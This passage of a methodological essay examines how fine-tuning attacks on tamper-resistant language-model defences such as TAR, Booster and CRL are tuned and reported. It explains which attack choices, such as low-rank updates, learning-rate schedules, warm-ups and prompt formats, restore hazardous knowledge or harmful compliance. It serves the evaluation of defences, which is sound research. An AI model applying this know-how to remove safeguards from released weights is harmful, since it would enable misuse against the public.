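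TAR gave little protection against low-rank updates, perhaps because Tamirisa and colleagues simulated only full-update attacks when training for biosecurity. They reported this weakness in the original paper, and Qi and colleagues reproduced it. But low-rank runs made up only 2 of the 28 attacks in the original paper's average. In the final version, switching from full to low-rank updates raised accuracy on the chemical-security questions only from 25 to 38 per cent, so the size of the effect depends on the subject too.

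### Numerical precision

To save memory, researchers often store each weight in 16 bits instead of 32, which makes it less precise. Neither team tested the effect of precision separately, and Qi and colleagues' table of attack configurations doesn't list it, so its contribution to their results is unknown. But simple arithmetic shows that it can matter.

Two runs with the same learning rate can differ if one stores its weights only in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, and the other also keeps a 32-bit copy. Neighbouring bfloat16 values around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If a weight is near 0.02 and the optimiser's update is 0.00002, a typical size for one Adam step at a learning rate of 0.00002, the change is less than half the spacing. Ordinary rounding then leaves the weight where it was, even after a thousand such steps. If the trainer applies the updates to a 32-bit copy instead, a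 thousand steps in one direction add up to 0.02 and double the weight. Many trainers do keep such a copy, but readers can't tell whether a paper's trainer did if the paper reports only the learning rate.

Runs with the same seed can also differ because floating-point numbers have limited precision. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on the hardware and the number of processors. Unstable training can amplify these small differences.

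### When training stops

Rice and colleagues showed that the stopping point in adversarial training can create a lead of 8 points. Reproducing a defence against tampering means copying both when the defender stops training the defence and when the tester stops attacking it.

TAR's simulated attacks lasted 64 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss in five 1,000-step attacks that differed only in data order. The loss stayed high for about 500 steps in every run, and then the runs began to diverge. A tester who stopped at 500 steps would have concluded that data order hardly matters, but by 1,000 steps the defence could hold or fail depending on that order.

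The effect of the stopping step can also be hard to separate from the effects of other choices. Qi and colleagues found that training TAR on its biology retain data, which should contain nothing hazardous, could restore much of the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio. They took this as a sign that the knowledge had never left the model. Tamirisa and colleagues also attacked TAR with retain data, and the model's average accuracy stayed at 24 per cent. But they trained for half as many steps and used no warm-up, so the two results don't contradict each other. It would take further runs to tell how much of the difference comes from the length of training and how much from the schedule.

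### The prompt and the way of reading the answer

The remaining choices involve no training. The standard procedure for WMDP is to give the model the plain question and see which of the answer letters A to D it considers the most likely next token. A tester can also wrap the question in the model's chat template, the markers that show where a user's message begins and ends. A third option is to add a special token that marks the start of the text. These choices look trivial, but Qi and colleagues found that they changed WMDP-Bio accuracy a lot:

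| Prompt format | No defence | First TAR checkpoint | Second TAR checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| Chat template | 56.5 | 30.0 | 25.1 |
| Start marker | 73.2 | 39.8 | 24.3 |
| Chat template and start marker | 50.2 | 35.4 | 25.1 |

With the plain question, the first TAR checkpoint appears to have lost all its hazardous knowledge, but adding the start marker alone raises its accuracy by almost 16 points. The undefended model's score also changes, and the gap between the two models falls from 47 points in the first row to about 15 in the last.

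Part of that narrowing comes from how the tester reads the answer. In the chat format, the models mostly replied in sentences, so the first token often wasn't a letter. Qi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o and human labellers read the full replies and pick out the chosen letter. They counted replies with no clear choice as wrong. The first checkpoint scored above 45 per cent whether GPT-4o or the humans read the replies. The new prompt format had raised its score from 24 to about 35 per cent, and reading the whole answer added at least 10 more points. The original evaluation had correctly recorded the model's first-token preferences, but these were a poor measure of what it knew.

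Cleaning the retain data fixed this weakness in the second checkpoint. Its accuracy stays near chance in all four formats, and reading the full replies doesn't raise it much. But the cleaning also made the model much worse at ordinary biology. When Qi and colleagues asked it 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", it often produced gibberish. They measured this by the perplexity that GPT-2, an older language model, assigned to the answers, where higher means less fluent. The undefended model scored 3.8, the first checkpoint 5.0 and the second 16.4.

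The second checkpoint did do better than the first on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It solved 21.1 per cent, compared with 4.0 for the first checkpoint and 54.7 for the undefended model. However, this score also depends on the prompt. With the start marker, the second checkpoint solved none of the problems, while the undefended model's score hardly changed. On MT-Bench, which grades conversation from 1 to 10, the marker instead raised the second checkpoint's score from 2.3 to 5.3. Qi and colleagues tried both formats on every usefulness test and reported the better score for each model. Using one format for all the tests would have made TAR look less useful than it is, either at programming or at conversation.

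## How hard must the attack be tuned when defences are judged by attacks?

Fine-tuning attacks have hyperparameters too, so researchers who compare defences by attacking them have to tune both the defences and the attack. A badly tuned baseline defence makes the new defence look better than it should, while a badly tuned attack does this for every defence, though by different amounts.

A badly tuned attack can change the ranking of defences. Suppose a long, gentle attack raises the harmfulness of a model protected by defence P to 0.7 and of one protected by defence Q to 0.3, while a short, aggressive attack raises them to 0.2 and 0.6. A team that runs only the long attack will rank Q first, and a team that runs only the short one will rank P first. A real attacker would use the more damaging attack against each defence, which gives 0.7 for P and 0.6 for Q.

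Real defences have different weaknesses because their designers had different attackers in mind. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen defences and found that each relies on a limited model of the attacker, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. TAR, for example, simulates full updates in training, and it held up much better against them than against low-rank updates.

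Designers also tend to improve a defence against the same attacks that later appear in their results table. Tamirisa and colleagues added a two-stage attack to TAR's training because such attacks had broken earlier versions. Average WMDP-Bio accuracy then fell from 58.7 to 29.7 per cent on the two test attacks of this type, and from 44.9 to 35.2 per cent over all the test attacks. This is a sensible way to improve a defence, and the test attacks were much longer than the simulated ones, but the older unlearning methods in the same table were not trained against such attacks.

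Tuning the attack once on the undefended model and reusing it on every defence wouldn't be enough, because it could miss settings that work against a particular defence. For example, someone tuning an attack on a model without TAR's early instability would have little reason to try the longer warm-up that overcomes it.

### A separate search for each model

Hossain and colleagues tuned the attack separately for each model in TamperBench. For a model D and one type of attack, they looked for

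max h(D, a), subject to u(D, a) ≥ 0.9 × u(D)

Here a is a configuration of the attack, h is the StrongREJECT score after the attack, and u(D) and u(D, a) are the MMLU-Pro scores before and after it. They tried 40 configurations for each pair of model and attack type, varying the learning rate, the length of training, the schedule, the prompt format and, for low-rank attacks, the rank. An optimisation program used the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. They discarded every configuration that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10 per cent and kept the most harmful of the rest.

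They searched this way for eight of their nine attack types on 21 models, for a total of 6,720 trials. Every model had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74, including the five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One attack type was the most damaging for 14 of the 21 models, so a team that ran only that type would have underestimated the worst case for the other seven.

After the search, some defended models had nearly the same worst-case score as the undefended one. CRL, a defence that trains the model to group its representations of harmful prompts together, scored 0.87, compared with 0.88 for undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The released TAR checkpoint scored 0.12 lower than the undefended model, but before any attack it scored only about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with the undefended model's 45 per cent.

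Some of TAR's advantage may come from this lost ability, because StrongREJECT scores vague or unconvincing answers lower. Hossain and colleagues found that, after attacks, small models refused about as often as larger ones but scored lower, mainly because their answers were worse. But lost ability doesn't explain all of TAR's resistance, because the TAR model still refused 38 per cent of harmful requests, averaged over the malicious attacks, compared with 10 per cent for the undefended model.

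A search like this can prove that a model is vulnerable but not that it is safe, since a 41st trial might do more damage. The search space matters as well as the number of trials. In a side experiment on one model, Hossain and colleagues found that adding two optimisers to the search did not make the attack stronger, while using a larger harmful dataset raised the best scores from about 0.63 to 0.7. The main search kept the amount of data fixed.

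The ninth type of attack, which alters the model's internal representations while it is answering, used a published configuration with no hyperparameter search, because each run takes seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning attack. It did comparatively little damage to models with 7 to 8 billion weights, but without a search it's hard to tell whether the attack is weak or just badly tuned for those models.

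### What the usefulness limit prevents

Unless the search for attack settings limits how much ability the model can lose, it may pick settings that make the model comply with every request but perform badly. When Hossain and colleagues chose configurations by harmfulness alone, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 per cent. Such a model may comply with a harmful request but be unable to give much real help, so its high harmfulness score would exaggerate the danger.

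The 10 per cent limit is a choice. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed it to 20 per cent, harmfulness scores rose further, especially for two of the Qwen3 models. The right limit depends on how capable a model the attacker needs, which no benchmark can determine.

The limit also doesn't penalise a defence for ability that the model lost before the attack. An attack on the undefended Llama model counts only if the model still scores at least about 40 per cent on MMLU-Pro afterwards, while the TAR checkpoint needs to score only about 16 per cent. Hossain and colleagues used a sample of 560 questions, so about ten extra wrong answers are enough to disqualify an attack on TAR.

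The choice of limit matters most for what Zloczower and colleagues call self-destruction defences, which are meant to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability. If testers measure only harmfulness, such a defence seems to fail as soon as the model complies, even when its answers are useless. With a usefulness limit, testers count ruining the model as a success for the defence.

### Training length as a hidden hyperparameter

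Most evaluations run an attack for a fixed number of steps and report the result at the end. The number of steps is a hyperparameter of the evaluation, but readers can't see how much the conclusion depends on it. Zloczower and colleagues showed this dependence by continuing the same attack and measuring the model along the way.

The researchers applied six defences to each of four chat models and attacked every defended model at three learning rates, which gives 72 defended runs. They attacked the four undefended models in the same way. Each attack lasted three epochs, or 3,375 steps, and they measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 checkpoints.

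In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Its StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with individual rises from 0.022 to 0.520. Undefended models also get worse under attack, so showing how much a defence helped requires a comparison with them. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after three epochs at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference: the six defended versions ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

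The other models gave more varied results. These four runs all used the highest learning rate:

| Defence and model | Final harmfulness | Ability at release | Ability at the end | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 | +19% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 | −13% |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 | −44% |
| VAA on Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 | −11% |

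Vaccine had a harmfulness score of 0.013 at release, so a tester who stopped early enough would have judged the defence successful. After three epochs, the model was far more harmful and also more capable. CTRAP, a self-destruction defence, did lose some ability as it became harmful. Its final model would count as a successful attack under a 15 per cent limit on lost ability, but not under a 10 per cent limit. This only shows how much the verdict can depend on the limit, because Zloczower and colleagues used a different test of ability from TamperBench's, and an earlier checkpoint of the same run might pass either limit.

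VAA on Zephyr is the clearest exception to the general pattern. Its harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But VAA had already reduced the model's ability by about a third from undefended Zephyr's score of 0.664, and nobody knows whether the defence would withstand a longer attack.

Zloczower and colleagues recommend reading such results as a curve. They draw on 2019 advice from Nicholas Carlini and colleagues for testing defences against adversarial examples, which was to plot the attack's success against the number of iterations and check that doubling the number doesn't help. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score reflects how long the attack ran more than how strong the defence is.

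Their own curves are less reliable for short attacks. They planned one learning-rate schedule for the full 3,375 steps, with a warm-up of 337 steps, and 15 of the 21 checkpoints fall within that warm-up. An attacker limited to 300 steps would use a schedule suited to that length and probably do more damage than the first 300 steps of a long run. The curves therefore can't show how little training is enough to break a defence. Measuring that would require tuning the attack separately for each length.

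This also weakens their conclusion that most defences delay an attack. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, as it did in the undefended model, so the delay may often have been small. Each run used one seed, and all used the same dataset and training objective. Still, harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, which is hard to explain by chance.

### Mean, worst case and fraction resisted

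The main table in the original TAR paper gave the mean over 28 attack configurations. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of them were variations on ordinary fine-tuning with a single dataset, while the other eight used three further datasets. The first dataset therefore accounted for 71 per cent of the average, compared with 25 per cent if all four datasets had counted equally. The two low-rank attacks, which largely broke the defence, accounted for only 7 per cent.

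A mean like this can hide a complete failure. If 26 attacks left accuracy at the chance level of 25 per cent and two restored it to 70 per cent, the mean would be 28 per cent.

The seven TAR results in the previous section's table show the same problem with real numbers. Their mean is 38 per cent. Leaving out the three variants that barely differ from the reference attack raises the mean to 47 per cent, although nothing about the model has changed. Other summaries of the same seven attacks support different claims:

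| Summary | Result for TAR | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 38 per cent | An attack picked at random from this list restores this much on average |
| Fraction resisted (accuracy below 30 per cent) | 4 of 7 | Most of the listed attacks fail |
| Worst case | 68 per cent | None of the listed attacks restores more than this |

The worst case is the relevant measure for deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one attack that works and can keep the model it produces. TAR did badly on that measure, given that the undefended model scored 71 per cent. It did better on the mean. In the final version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues report an average of 35.2 per cent for TAR over 26 attacks on biosecurity, compared with 61.3 per cent for the next best method. Both results are correct, because TAR blocked many attacks that broke the other methods but didn't stop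 an attacker who used low-rank updates. The final version also shows the result of each attack, so readers can make their own summary.

The fraction of attacks a defence resists gives some indication of how much effort an attacker needs. If three of seven attacks work and an attacker tries them in random order, the first success takes two attempts on average. If two of 28 work, it takes nearly ten. But attackers don't choose at random. Low-rank updates need little compute and are widely used, so many attackers would probably try them early.

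The mean is more useful for accidental damage, where a developer with no bad intentions fine-tunes a model and weakens its safeguards. Qi and colleagues treat this as an average-case safety problem and deliberate attack as a worst-case security problem. The configurations tested must then resemble what ordinary users do. Protection against accidental damage and protection against attackers need separate evidence, as CRL's results in TamperBench show. Its average harmfulness after fine-tuning on harmless data was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, but after malicious attacks both averaged 0.85. The 0.26 probably overestimates accidental damage, because Hossain and colleagues picked the most harmful configuration in each search, and ordinary users aren't looking for it.

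### Defences that claim only limited resistance

A reasonable objection to all this searching is that a defence's designers may claim only that it resists a certain amount of tampering, and an attack beyond that amount doesn't refute them. The final TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, so an attack that succeeded after 3,375 steps wouldn't refute that claim. Some of the defences that Zloczower and colleagues surveyed were meant for commercial fine-tuning services, where the provider controls the later training.

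Qi and colleagues accept that limited claims can be useful and compare them to the ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so the rating is still correct if a burglar opens the safe in an hour.

I think the comparison also shows that a limited claim must restrict the attacker's resources but not their skill. The rating limits the burglar's time and tools but assumes an expert who uses the tools as well as possible. A limit on the number of training steps is similar because extra steps cost money, but a limit to one learning-rate schedule is different because switching schedules costs nothing.

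Testers who respect a claimed budget of 500 steps should therefore still search over everything the attacker can change without using more steps, including the seeds and schedules that Qi and colleagues used to break RepNoise and TAR.

The attack budget also needs a justification. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker won't spend a large fraction of what it cost to train the model, since the attacker could then train an unprotected model instead. This is a sound argument for an upper limit, but it implies one far above the 500 steps they use as an example. They also acknowledge that attackers can eventually get around a tamper-resistant safeguard, and that it mainly raises the initial cost of an attack.

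So the objection protects the original paper from an unfair verdict, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to release a model's weights, because the attacker will choose the budget. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Booster with settings found by a special search cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model under a weakened attack, but no version of Booster brought harmfulness below 0.82 under the full-strength attack. A comparison should report both results with their attack budgets. If two defences are claimed to resist different budgets, testers can tune the attack at several budgets and compare the defences at each one.

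Even modest claims, such as resistance to harmless fine-tuning, need testing. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model protected by RepNoise on just 100 harmless examples largely restored its tendency to answer harmful questions.

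## When is it fair to run a method with its published hyperparameters?

A comparison can be unfair to a defence if the testers trained the defence badly, even if the attack is well tuned. When rerunning another team's method, the simplest way to choose hyperparameters is to copy the published ones. This is sometimes the fairest option, but settings that worked on the designers' model and data can make the same method perform badly on a different model or dataset.

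### The case for copying

A method's published hyperparameters are the only ones its designers have vouched for. The designers wanted good results and knew the method best, so if a defence fails with those settings, they can't easily object that the testers chose a bad configuration.

Requiring everyone to use the published hyperparameters also prevents researchers from accidentally weakening an old method by choosing poor settings for it. Those who rerun an old method are often proposing a new one, so they have a stake in the outcome. The triplet loss seems to have been weakened in this way when a 2016 paper set its margin to about ten times the best value. Readers can also easily check whether a paper used the published values.

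Published settings also come with a published result, so a team can check its reproduction against it. Suppose a team rebuilds a defence in its own code, applies it to a new model and finds no benefit. The defence may be weak on that model, or the code may contain a mistake. To find out, the team can run its code in the original setting. If it reproduces the published result, the code is probably sound, and the failure on the new model needs another explanation. If it doesn't, the team can run the designers' own code in the same test. Reproducing the result that way would point to a fault in the rebuilt version, while another failure would suggest that the published result depends on luck or on something the designers didn't record.

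### Seven reproduction checks

Hossain and colleagues ran some check of this kind on each of the seven defences that they rebuilt for TamperBench. For four of them, they compared a defended model with an undefended one:

| Defence | Test | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Fine-tuning attack on Llama-2-7B, StrongREJECT score | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| CTRL | Fine-tuning attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, StrongREJECT score | 0.58 | 0.37 |
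| TAR | Five attacks from the TAR paper, average StrongREJECT score | 0.760 | 0.717 |
| CRL | Automated search for adversarial prompts, success rate | 15% | 5% |

CTRL rewrites training examples to make them more predictable to a model, on the theory that safe answers tend to be predictable. The benefit from TAR is small, even though Hossain and colleagues copied the original code. They don't compare these four results with published figures, so the table shows that the rebuilt defences have some effect, but not whether they work as well as the originals.

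T-Vaccine, which disturbs the model's internal representations while safety-training selected layers, got a stricter check. The T-Vaccine paper reports that a defended Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on data that was 10 per cent harmful, gave harmful answers 15.0 per cent of the time and reached 92.4 per cent accuracy on the fine-tuning task. The rebuilt version gave harmful answers 7 per cent of the time and reached 91.2 per cent accuracy. The results don't match exactly, but the rebuilt defence was safer, so there is no sign that the new code weakened it.

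With two defences, the published settings didn't work in the new code. SDD trains a model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, so that later harmful training also damages its general abilities. Hossain and colleagues found little effect at the SDD paper's learning rate of 0.0000005, so they used a rate 40 times higher. The defence then resisted fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, and the model lost general ability after fine-tuning on 50 or 100. This matched the pattern they were trying to replicate, though not the exact numbers. The original rate may have failed because of rounding. If the weights were stored in 16 bits with no 32-bit copy, updates that small would leave most of them unchanged. Hossain and colleagues don't report testing this.

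For CTRL, Hossain and colleagues cut the training from 50 epochs to 5 because the longer run made the model forget too much. Both changes helped the defence, but they mean that the paper's description of its main comparison as using "default hyperparameters" isn't quite accurate for SDD and CTRL.

The last of the seven, RSN-Tune, retrains only the neurons that respond to harmful requests and play little part in other tasks. Its designers meant it to stop harmless fine-tuning from weakening a model's safeguards. Hossain and colleagues found no evidence of this benefit with their own version or with the designers' code, so a mistake in their version is an unlikely explanation. Since the defence hadn't worked in this easier test, readers can't attribute its poor result in the main comparison to the new models or the stronger attacks.

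### Why good settings can fail elsewhere

The learning rate is the clearest example of a setting that may not transfer. Take a model with one weight w and the loss ½cw², where c is the curvature, or how steeply the loss bends. The gradient is cw, so one training step with learning rate η gives

w ← w − ηcw = (1 − ηc)w

The best value of w is 0. If c is 1, a learning rate of 1 reaches it in a single step. If c is 3, the same learning rate turns w into −2w, so the error doubles with every step and training diverges. Language models are far more complicated, but their losses also differ in curvature, so a learning rate that is safe for one can be too high for another.

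When the dataset size changes but the batch size doesn't, a researcher can't keep both the published number of epochs and the published number of steps. Suppose a paper trains for five epochs on 400 examples with a batch size of 32, which takes about 63 steps. On a dataset of 4,000 examples, five epochs take 625 steps, ten times as many. If the researcher keeps the 63 steps instead, the model sees each example a tenth as often on average.

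Loss weights have a similar problem because they balance quantities whose sizes depend on the model and data. If the retain loss is twice as large on a new dataset, the old retain weight α gives it twice the influence. In the first section's example of gradient difference, doubling α reversed which of two models scored better.

Designers also choose settings to suit a particular measure. The T-Vaccine paper measured usefulness by how well a model performed after fine-tuning on an ordinary task. Settings that do well on that measure can still leave the model damaged before fine-tuning.

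Finally, using published hyperparameters can favour a new method over older ones. If a paper proposes method X and runs an older method Y with Y's published settings, only X has been tuned for the paper's model, dataset and metric. An independent benchmark largely avoids this problem because it has no method of its own, although some methods may still have been tuned on setups closer to the benchmark's than others.

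### The rebuilt defences on new models

Hossain and colleagues applied their seven rebuilt defences to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and tuned the attacks separately for each of the 21 defended models. Most of the defences made little difference. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD each left the average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

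On the two Llama models, CTRL and T-Vaccine cut MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, yet average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so random guessing would score about 0.10. A model that scores lower has probably stopped answering the question, and the transcripts support this. The model trained with CTRL kept repeating the answer to one of the few worked examples in the prompt. The model trained with T-Vaccine usually copied an example word for word, stopped too early or answered wrongly.

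The worked examples were only part of the problem. Without them, the CTRL model still scored 0.08 and sometimes repeated a single word, while the T-Vaccine model scored 0.07 and refused many harmless questions.

Llama models collapse under both methods in the results table, but for CTRL, the ordinary part of the protocol is enough to cause this. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same mixture of datasets without CTRL's rewriting step, which is the whole idea of the method. That model behaved the same way when the prompt contained worked examples, and it scored only 0.03 without them. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the hyperparameters or the data may need adjusting, but they don't report trying this. CTRL's score of 0.08 therefore can't count as evidence against rewriting the data.

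The control also takes only one extra training run, while a hyperparameter search takes dozens. Whenever a baseline collapses, researchers could rerun the same protocol without the part that makes the method distinctive and check whether the model still breaks.

They report no such control for T-Vaccine, so its collapse has at least two possible explanations. The settings may suit Llama-2-7B, on which the rebuilt version passed its reproduction check, but not Llama-3. Or T-Vaccine may damage Llama-2 just as badly, and fine-tuning on an ordinary task may then remove the damage. The reproduction check would have missed this because it measured accuracy only after fine-tuning. Testing the defended Llama-2 model on MMLU-Pro would help decide between these explanations, and a hyperparameter search on Llama-3 would show whether any configuration avoids the damage.

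If ordinary fine-tuning removes the damage, a company that sells fine-tuning as a service might accept it, since its customers always train the model further. Someone who releases a chat model for immediate use could not accept the damage, even if later fine-tuning would remove it.

### What a search for better settings changed

Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings for only two defences, Booster and a variant of TAR they call TAR-V. TAR-V comes from the T-Vaccine code base and simulates an attack with a single step of plain gradient descent, whereas the original TAR uses 64 steps of an Adam-type optimiser. A researcher who took "TAR" from that code base would be running a much weaker defence under the same name. For the same reason, we can infer little from the TAR-V results about how tuning would affect TAR.

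They searched in three stages:

1. They tuned a weakened attack on the undefended model. It could use at most 64 training steps, and only 2 per cent of its data was harmful.
2. They tried 30 configurations of the defence and kept the one that left the model least harmful after that attack.
3. They tuned both the weakened attack and the full-strength attack again, this time against the chosen defence.

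The third stage keeps the test from overstating a defence's robustness, because a defence chosen to resist one fixed attack might be easy to break with a slightly different one.

Hossain and colleagues present the following drops in harmfulness under the weakened attack as the benefit of the search. With Booster, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. With TAR-V on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it fell from 0.39 to 0.22. The first number in each pair is therefore probably the score with the defence's default settings, but the wording could also refer to the undefended model. If it is the default score, testing Booster with default settings would have missed almost all the protection it could give against this attack on Qwen3-8B. If it is the undefended score, the figures show how well the tuned defence worked but not how much tuning contributed.

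The effect of tuning on usefulness is clearer because Hossain and colleagues explicitly compare the tuned and default settings. In five of six cases, the model lost less ability with the tuned defence. For example, tuning reduced the loss on MMLU-Pro from 0.14 to 0.08 for Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 0.13 to 0.07 for TAR-V on Llama-3-8B. The search selected only for low harmfulness, so the greater loss of ability under the published settings didn't make the model safer, at least against the weakened attack.

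Tuning made no practical difference against the full-strength attack. Harmfulness was at least 0.82 for both defences on all three models, with either default or tuned settings. Some other configuration might resist it, because the full-strength attack was tested only against the default settings and the settings that did best in a search against the weaker attack. The published settings were a poor guide to how these defences compare under light tampering, but a good enough guide to what happens under heavy tampering. Whether it is fair to copy published settings therefore depends partly on the claim. Mediocre settings are less likely to invalidate a finding that a defence fails by a wide margin than a ranking of several defences that partly work.

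### Released checkpoints and rebuilt versions

Evaluators who use a released checkpoint don't have to choose training settings, because the defence's designers have already trained the model. TAR and CRL are the two defences that Hossain and colleagues tested both as released checkpoints and as rebuilt versions.

After malicious fine-tuning, both versions of CRL were about as harmful as the undefended model, so errors in the rebuilt version are unlikely to explain the weak result. But CRL was designed to resist adversarial prompts and tampering with internal representations, and the rebuilt version did make adversarial prompts less successful. It is fair to conclude that CRL does part of its intended job but offers little protection against harmful fine-tuning.

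The rebuilt version of TAR lowered average harmfulness by 0.06 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while the released version lowered it by 0.35, from 0.76 for the undefended model to 0.41. Hossain and colleagues scored the released version with a second judge, a small model that they can run locally, so the two reductions aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

Achieving this left the released model with a very low MMLU-Pro score. Some of the loss came from answers that didn't name a letter, but when a language model graded the full answers, the score rose only from 18 to 24 per cent. Among the rebuilt defences, Hossain and colleagues single out only CTRL and T-Vaccine for a large loss of ability, so the rebuilt TAR probably lost less. If so, the released checkpoint is a much stronger form of TAR than the rebuilt one, but it also loses much more ability. The code came from the same source,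 so the difference probably lies in the configuration, the data or some other part of the training protocol. A paper that tested only one of them would mislead readers about the method.

### When nobody can simply copy

Sometimes a method's designers never tested it on anything like the new problem. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, tested unlearning methods for image classifiers on ImageNet-1K, which has 1.28 million images, and removed 100 to 300 of its 1,000 classes. The eight earlier papers they list mostly removed a single class from much smaller datasets, such as CIFAR-10 with 60,000 images or Tiny ImageNet with 110,000. Two methods, random labelling and SalUn, did well on CIFAR-10 but much worse on ImageNet-1K.

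Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Erase at the Core*, give accuracies for removing 100 random classes from ImageNet-1K. Two of the three also worked on the earlier study, so this isn't independent confirmation, but the figures show what went wrong:

| Model | Accuracy on forget set, per cent | Accuracy on retain set, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.0 | 84.5 |
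| Pseudo-labelling | 0.6 | 79.5 |
| SalUn | 23.3 | 39.8 |
| Random labelling | 4.3 | 9.6 |

Random labelling and pseudo-labelling both fine-tune the model on the forget set with wrong labels. Random labelling picks the wrong label at random, while pseudo-labelling uses the class to which the model assigns the highest probability once the forgotten classes are excluded. Random labelling destroyed the classifier, but pseudo-labelling hardly harmed it.

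The random labels themselves may have made the model forget nearly everything, but a learning rate that is too high or training that runs too long would have the same effect. Random labels contradict the model's predictions more strongly than pseudo-labels do and so tend to give larger gradients, so random labelling may need a lower learning rate. We can't tell from the accuracies which explanation is right. That would take a search over the learning rate and the length of training for each method at this scale.

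Other researchers depart from earlier settings on purpose. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight checkpoints of each. They started from earlier implementations and then changed the hyperparameters with two aims: gradual progress from one checkpoint to the next, and a high unlearning score by the end. They defined the score as

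S = [(W₀ − W) − (U₀ − U)] / (W₀ − W_chance)

where W₀ and W are the original and unlearned models' accuracies on WMDP-Bio, U₀ and U are their usefulness scores, and W_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. The original model scores 0. A model that has dropped to chance on WMDP-Bio without becoming any less useful scores 1.

Che and colleagues sensibly aimed for gradual progress because they wanted models with varying degrees of unlearning to study how different attacks relate to one another. This aim is less suitable for ranking the methods, because a method that works best with a few large steps would have to give up its best configuration. They still report a ranking. Representation rerouting, which pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text away from their original direction, ranked first with a score of 0.96. Gradient difference scored 0.17 and TAR scored 0.09.

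Che and colleagues simulated attacks of 16 steps instead of the original 64, but this change alone doesn't explain TAR's low score. They also included a checkpoint released by TAR's designers as a ninth TAR model and reported the highest-scoring model for each method, so the released checkpoint can't have scored above 0.09 either. TAR scored low mainly because of poor fluency. The best TAR model came close to chance on WMDP-Bio, but its MT-Bench conversation score was 1.2 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

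Gradient difference had no such safeguard. Che and colleagues multiplied its forget loss by 14, and the resulting model scored 1.3 on MT-Bench. A smaller multiplier might have preserved more fluency or left more hazardous knowledge in place. Che and colleagues list the final hyperparameters for each method but not the alternatives they tried, so readers can't judge how close 0.17 is to the best result gradient difference can achieve.

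A method is furthest from its published settings when it is moved to a different task. Zloczower and colleagues built the six defences for their four chat models using the designers' code where it was available. For Vaccine, VAA, SDD and SAM-unlearning, they searched for a configuration that combined low harmfulness with high ability. For Booster and CTRAP, they took the last checkpoint saved before an early-stopping rule ended the training.

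SAM-unlearning required the largest change. It combines NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique that looks for weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. Its designers used it to remove the biology knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests. Zloczower and colleagues adapted it for safety training by keeping the objective but replacing the biology texts with harmful answers. Because the original results were on biology, they had none to reproduce for the new task. On Zephyr, one of the four models, the model trained with the adapted version was more harmful than the other defended models even before any attack. This may mean that the idea doesn't suit safety training, or only that this version didn't work on Zephyr.

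Zloczower and colleagues limit their comparison to "these particular instantiations of each defense". That is enough to test whether resistance fades as an attack continues, because the test needs defences that work reasonably well at the start, not the best possible version of each. The same comparison would not be enough to rank SAM-unlearning against SDD as general methods.

### Which settings to use

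These cases suggest that the rule should depend on the kind of comparison. If the published settings fail in the testers' own code, as they did for SDD and CTRL, the testers should first check whether those settings work in the designers' code. If the settings still have to change, the testers should choose values that favour the method and report the old value, the new value and the reason.

- **Same model, data and task.** Use the published settings, since the designers tuned the method for exactly this case. Run the reproduction check with several seeds, and test the released checkpoint as well if there is one.
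- **New model.** Run the reproduction check on the original model first. Then search on the new model, at least over the learning rate and the length of training, and include the published configuration among the candidates. The search then can't pick anything that scores worse than the published settings on the selection score. Report both results, because the difference shows how well the settings transferred. A team that can't afford a search should limit its claim to the method with its published settings on that model.
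- **New dataset.** Do the same, but also search over the loss weights, and state whether the number of steps or the number of epochs stayed fixed.
- **New task.** Treat the published settings as a starting point with no special authority. Before any attack, check that the method achieves its immediate aim, such as making the model refuse. Describe the result as an adaptation, and don't count its failure against the original method.
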